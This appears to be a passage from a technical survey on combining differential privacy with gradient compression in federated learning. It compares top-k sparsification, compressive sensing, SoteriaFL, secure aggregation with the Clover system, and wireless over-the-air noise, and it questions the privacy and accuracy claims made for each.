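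The client can avoid sending positions. In *Gradient Sparsification Can Improve Performance of Differentially-Private Convex Machine Learning* (Farokhi, 2020), the client keeps the κ largest entries and computes a small number of random weighted sums of the resulting vector. It adds Laplace noise to these sums, and an algorithm then searches for a sparse vector that fits them. Every sum can involve every position, so the noise protects the choice of positions as well as the values.

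The noise has to cover a large change, however, because top-k is sensitive to near-ties. If an update changes from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50), it moves only about 0.014, but the top-1 messages, (0.50, 0) and (0, 0.50), are about 0.71 apart, or 50 times as far. Farokhi's noise therefore allows for two completely different selections, even if the datasets differ in only one of n records. This noise stays the same however much data the client has, whereas without top-k it could shrink in proportion to 1/n, as the effect of one record on an average gradient does.

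### Accuracy at a stated ε

*Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and colleagues, 2020) reports larger gains than Fed-SPA. Its method uses compressive sensing, which recovers a mostly zero vector from relatively few weighted sums of its entries. Each client describes its update as a sum of waves of different frequencies, keeps only the low-frequency coefficients, clips them and adds noise. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of these noisy coefficients across clients, and the server looks for a sparse update that fits it. The differential privacy guarantee covers all of a client's data, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

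The main test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 100 clients per round and a model of 1,663,370 weights. When Kerkouche and colleagues used full updates, they clipped each one to length 2.15. The noise in the average then had a length of about 43, some 20 times the maximum length of the average update. When they used only 5% of the coefficients, they clipped to 0.47, and the noise had a length of about 2.1, or 4.4 times the maximum.

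The table shows the best accuracy over 200 rounds. The private results had an ε between 0.84 and 1, except the uncompressed one, whose accuracy peaked after 25 rounds, at ε = 0.69.

| Share of numbers sent | Compressive sensing, no noise | Compressive sensing, private | Random entries, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| 10% | 85% | 73% | 77% |
| 20% | 87% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% (no compression) | 87% | 61% | 61% |

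Compression raised the accuracy of private training from 61% to as much as 80%, but the best result came from sending random entries, which doesn't require compressive sensing. In that baseline, the server changes only the entries it receives and doesn't scale them up, so sending a random fifth of the entries is much like sending all of them and taking steps a fifth as large. Smaller steps let the noise from different rounds average out.

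The uncompressed private method used the same learning rate as training without noise, so a smaller rate might have closed part of the gap. On records from 1.2 million US hospital admissions, compression gave no such gain in predicting which patients would die in hospital. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients who died and patients who survived, was 69% with 5% of the coefficients and 70% without compression. Compression did reduce the data sent per client from 89 megabytes to under 5.

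Lin (2022), in *On the Interaction Between Differential Privacy and Gradient Compression in Deep Learning*, added noise to gradients before compressing them with a form of top-k or with PowerSGD. On a small CIFAR-10 network, compression raised accuracy by 11.6 percentage points at ε = 4.86. When the task was to identify the language of surnames, top-k added 5.1 points and PowerSGD added 10.4, but at ε = 50.92, which is practically no privacy guarantee. For two larger models, ResNet-18 and BERT, noise reduced accuracy to about that of random guessing, and compression barely helped.

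Lin explains the gains through bias and variance. Noise makes an update vary widely around the right value, while these compressors pull it towards zero. On CIFAR-10, compression cut the mean squared error of the noisy gradient from 353 to 14. This measure needs some caution, because an update of all zeros would contain no noise but wouldn't improve the model.

The gain on CIFAR-10 also depended on when Lin measured it. Without compression, private accuracy peaked within ten epochs and then fell. The less compressed versions were more accurate during those first epochs, but the order had reversed by the end of 100 epochs. Stopping earlier would have achieved some of the same benefit and used less of the privacy budget.

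Clipping harder is another way to pull an update towards zero. Lin approximates the squared error of a noisy update of m entries as

(‖g‖ − C)² + mC²σ²,

where C is the clipping bound and σ the noise per unit of C. The best bound by this formula is C = ‖g‖/(1 + mσ²), which can be far below the typical gradient length that developers often use. Clipping closer to this value improved accuracy in most of Lin's tasks, by up to 6.5 points, though not on CIFAR-10. An experiment that credits compression with an improvement should therefore tune clipping, step size and stopping time for the uncompressed method too.

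Farokhi's analysis indicates when sparsification should help a convex model, one whose error has no misleading local minima, such as linear regression. After long training, and leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the bound on the excess error is

√(d − κ) + κ² · ln(d/κ)/ε.

The first term comes from dropping entries and the second from noise. Without sparsification, the bound has only a noise term, of order d/ε. For d = 1,000 and κ = 5, the sparsified bound is about 164 at ε = 1, compared with 1,000 for the full gradient. At ε = 100, it is about 33, compared with 10. Keeping more entries quickly removes the advantage at ε = 1, where the noise term alone is about 1,565 for κ = 20.

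In a linear regression that predicted interest rates from 10,000 loan records, sparsification likewise helped at ε = 1 but not at a larger value. In the Fed-SPA experiments, sending fewer entries also worked better when ε was small. But in Farokhi's algorithm, ε applies to a single step, and the experiment took about 1,000 steps. At ε = 1 per step, simple addition gives a total of about 1,000, which is far too large to be a meaningful privacy guarantee for the trained model.

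### The saving in communication

SoteriaFL is designed to reduce bandwidth at a fixed privacy level rather than to improve accuracy. Each client adds noise to its gradient, subtracts a reference vector shared with the server, and compresses the difference. The client and server then move the reference towards the new gradient. The reference is computed from messages that were already private, so the steps after adding noise are still post-processing.

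SoteriaFL needs fewer rounds than compressing the noisy gradient directly. When each client has a large number of records, m, SoteriaFL's number of rounds is proportional to m, as in earlier private methods without compression, while direct compression needs a number proportional to m².

Li and colleagues say that compression saves communication without a loss of privacy or utility, but their bounds show some loss of accuracy. If clients use rand-k to send one in every r entries, total communication falls by a factor of r^(3/2), while the bound on the remaining squared gradient, their measure of accuracy, rises by a factor of √r. Sending 10% of the entries therefore cuts communication by a factor of about 32 and makes the accuracy bound about 3.2 times worse. Part of the saving comes from training for about a third as many rounds. The result also requires at least r³ clients, which is 1,000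 if each client sends 10% of its entries and a million if each sends 1%.

In tests on logistic regression and a small MNIST network at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻³, the compressed methods made more progress per bit sent than the uncompressed ones. This is good evidence for choosing SoteriaFL when bandwidth is scarce, but it doesn't suggest that compression supplied any of the privacy, because the clients added as much noise as the theorem requires without compression.

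### Making compressed updates add up

Because secure aggregation lets the server see only a sum, the server can't decompress each message before adding it. Suppose one client's top-2 message contains 0.8 and −0.6 for positions 1 and 4, and another's contains 0.5 and 0.7 for positions 2 and 4. Adding the lists of values gives 1.3 and 0.1, but the 1.3 is useless because it combines values for two different weights. The clients could fill in the zeros themselves and encrypt full-length vectors, but that would undo the compression.

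Linear compression solves the problem. If every client multiplies its update by the same matrix Φ, then

Φx₁ + Φx₂ = Φ(x₁ + x₂),

so the sum of the compressed updates is the compressed sum. The server decompresses only once, after the addition, and never needs a single client's message. Kerkouche and colleagues rely on this property, and it also holds for Count Sketch with shared hash functions and for rand-k with shared positions. The decompression step doesn't have to be linear, because it acts on the sum alone.

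The server also keeps the error-feedback memory, in compressed form, so clients can join for a single round without storing anything. Because the server updates this memory from sums that are already noisy, the memory needs no extra noise.

Quantization works with secure aggregation if all clients use the same evenly spaced levels. With levels 0.1 apart, for example, the clients send whole numbers, and the server multiplies the total by 0.1. QSGD in its usual form does not work with secure aggregation, because each client scales the levels by the norm of its own update. Secure aggregation also reduces the saving from quantization, because each encrypted number needs enough bits to hold the total. If 100 clients each send a number from 0 to 3, the total can reach 300, so each encrypted entry takes 9 bits instead of 2.

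Top-k is the hardest method to combine with secure aggregation because clients rarely select the same positions. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) reviews several ways around this. The server can choose common positions using public data, if suitable data exist, or choose them at random, though random choice usually makes the model less accurate. Clients can combine their selections into one list, but this uses more bandwidth. Trusted hardware can add the messages in isolation, but attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware. The review also cites an attack that inferred the labels of clients' data from top-k positions alone, so hiding the values is not enough to protect privacy.

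The paper's own system, Clover, hides both values and positions by dividing the work among three servers run by different organisations. Each client splits its k values, and a compact description of how to move them into place in a full-length vector, into random-looking shares. The servers rearrange the values while they are still in shares, so no server has access to the values or their positions. They then add up the clients' vectors, also in shares. Each server adds its own random noise in shares, and together they reveal only the noisy total.

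The noise gives the trained model a DP guarantee, while the secret sharing protects the top-k messages. The amount of data a client sends depends on k, not on the size of the model. For 100 vectors of 100,000 entries each, with 1% of the entries non-zero, Clover needed up to 1,602 times less communication between servers than a general-purpose cryptographic method. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of central DP without sparsification.

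Clover includes checks against a server that tampers with the calculation or chooses its noise dishonestly. These checks increased communication between servers about 2.7-fold and running time up to 3.7-fold. Clients still have to trust the organisations running the servers not to pool their shares, which together are enough to reconstruct every update. Compression does not remove the need for that trust, and top-k is why the cryptography has to be so complex.

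### When the radio channel supplies the noise

Some wireless designs add no artificial noise but still claim a DP guarantee, because the radio receiver is noisy anyway. Phones transmit their compressed updates at the same moment and on the same frequencies, and the signals add up in the air. Each phone adjusts its transmission to the state of its channel, so that all the updates arrive at the same scale. If a is that scale and z the receiver's noise, the server receives

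a · (x₁ + … + x_N) + z.

Dividing by a gives the sum of the updates with noise z/a. If σ_z is the standard deviation of z in each entry and the phones clip their updates to length C, the usual Gaussian formula applies with σ = σ_z/a. An ε of 0.5 with δ = 10⁻⁵ for one round requires

σ_z/a ≥ 9.7C.

The phones meet this condition by transmitting at low enough power. Compression saves energy and radio time because the phones send fewer numbers. But channel noise affects accuracy just as artificial noise of the same size would, so a phone that lowers its power to satisfy DP loses as much accuracy as one that adds noise.

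The important difference is that the party the clients want protection from usually controls the receiver, where much of the noise arises. An operator with 100 antennas whose noise is independent could average their signals and reduce the noise to a tenth, raising ε from 0.5 to more than 4. A dishonest operator could also misreport the state of the channel so that phones transmit more strongly. An eavesdropper near one phone might receive that phone's signal clearly and the others only faintly, without the noise or mixing that the proof assumes.

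The guarantee therefore covers only receivers at least as noisy as the one in the proof. Relying on it means trusting the server's operator to describe the equipment and channel honestly, and assuming that nobody nearby has a better receiver. Noise that the client generates itself requires neither assumption, because it is in the message before transmission.
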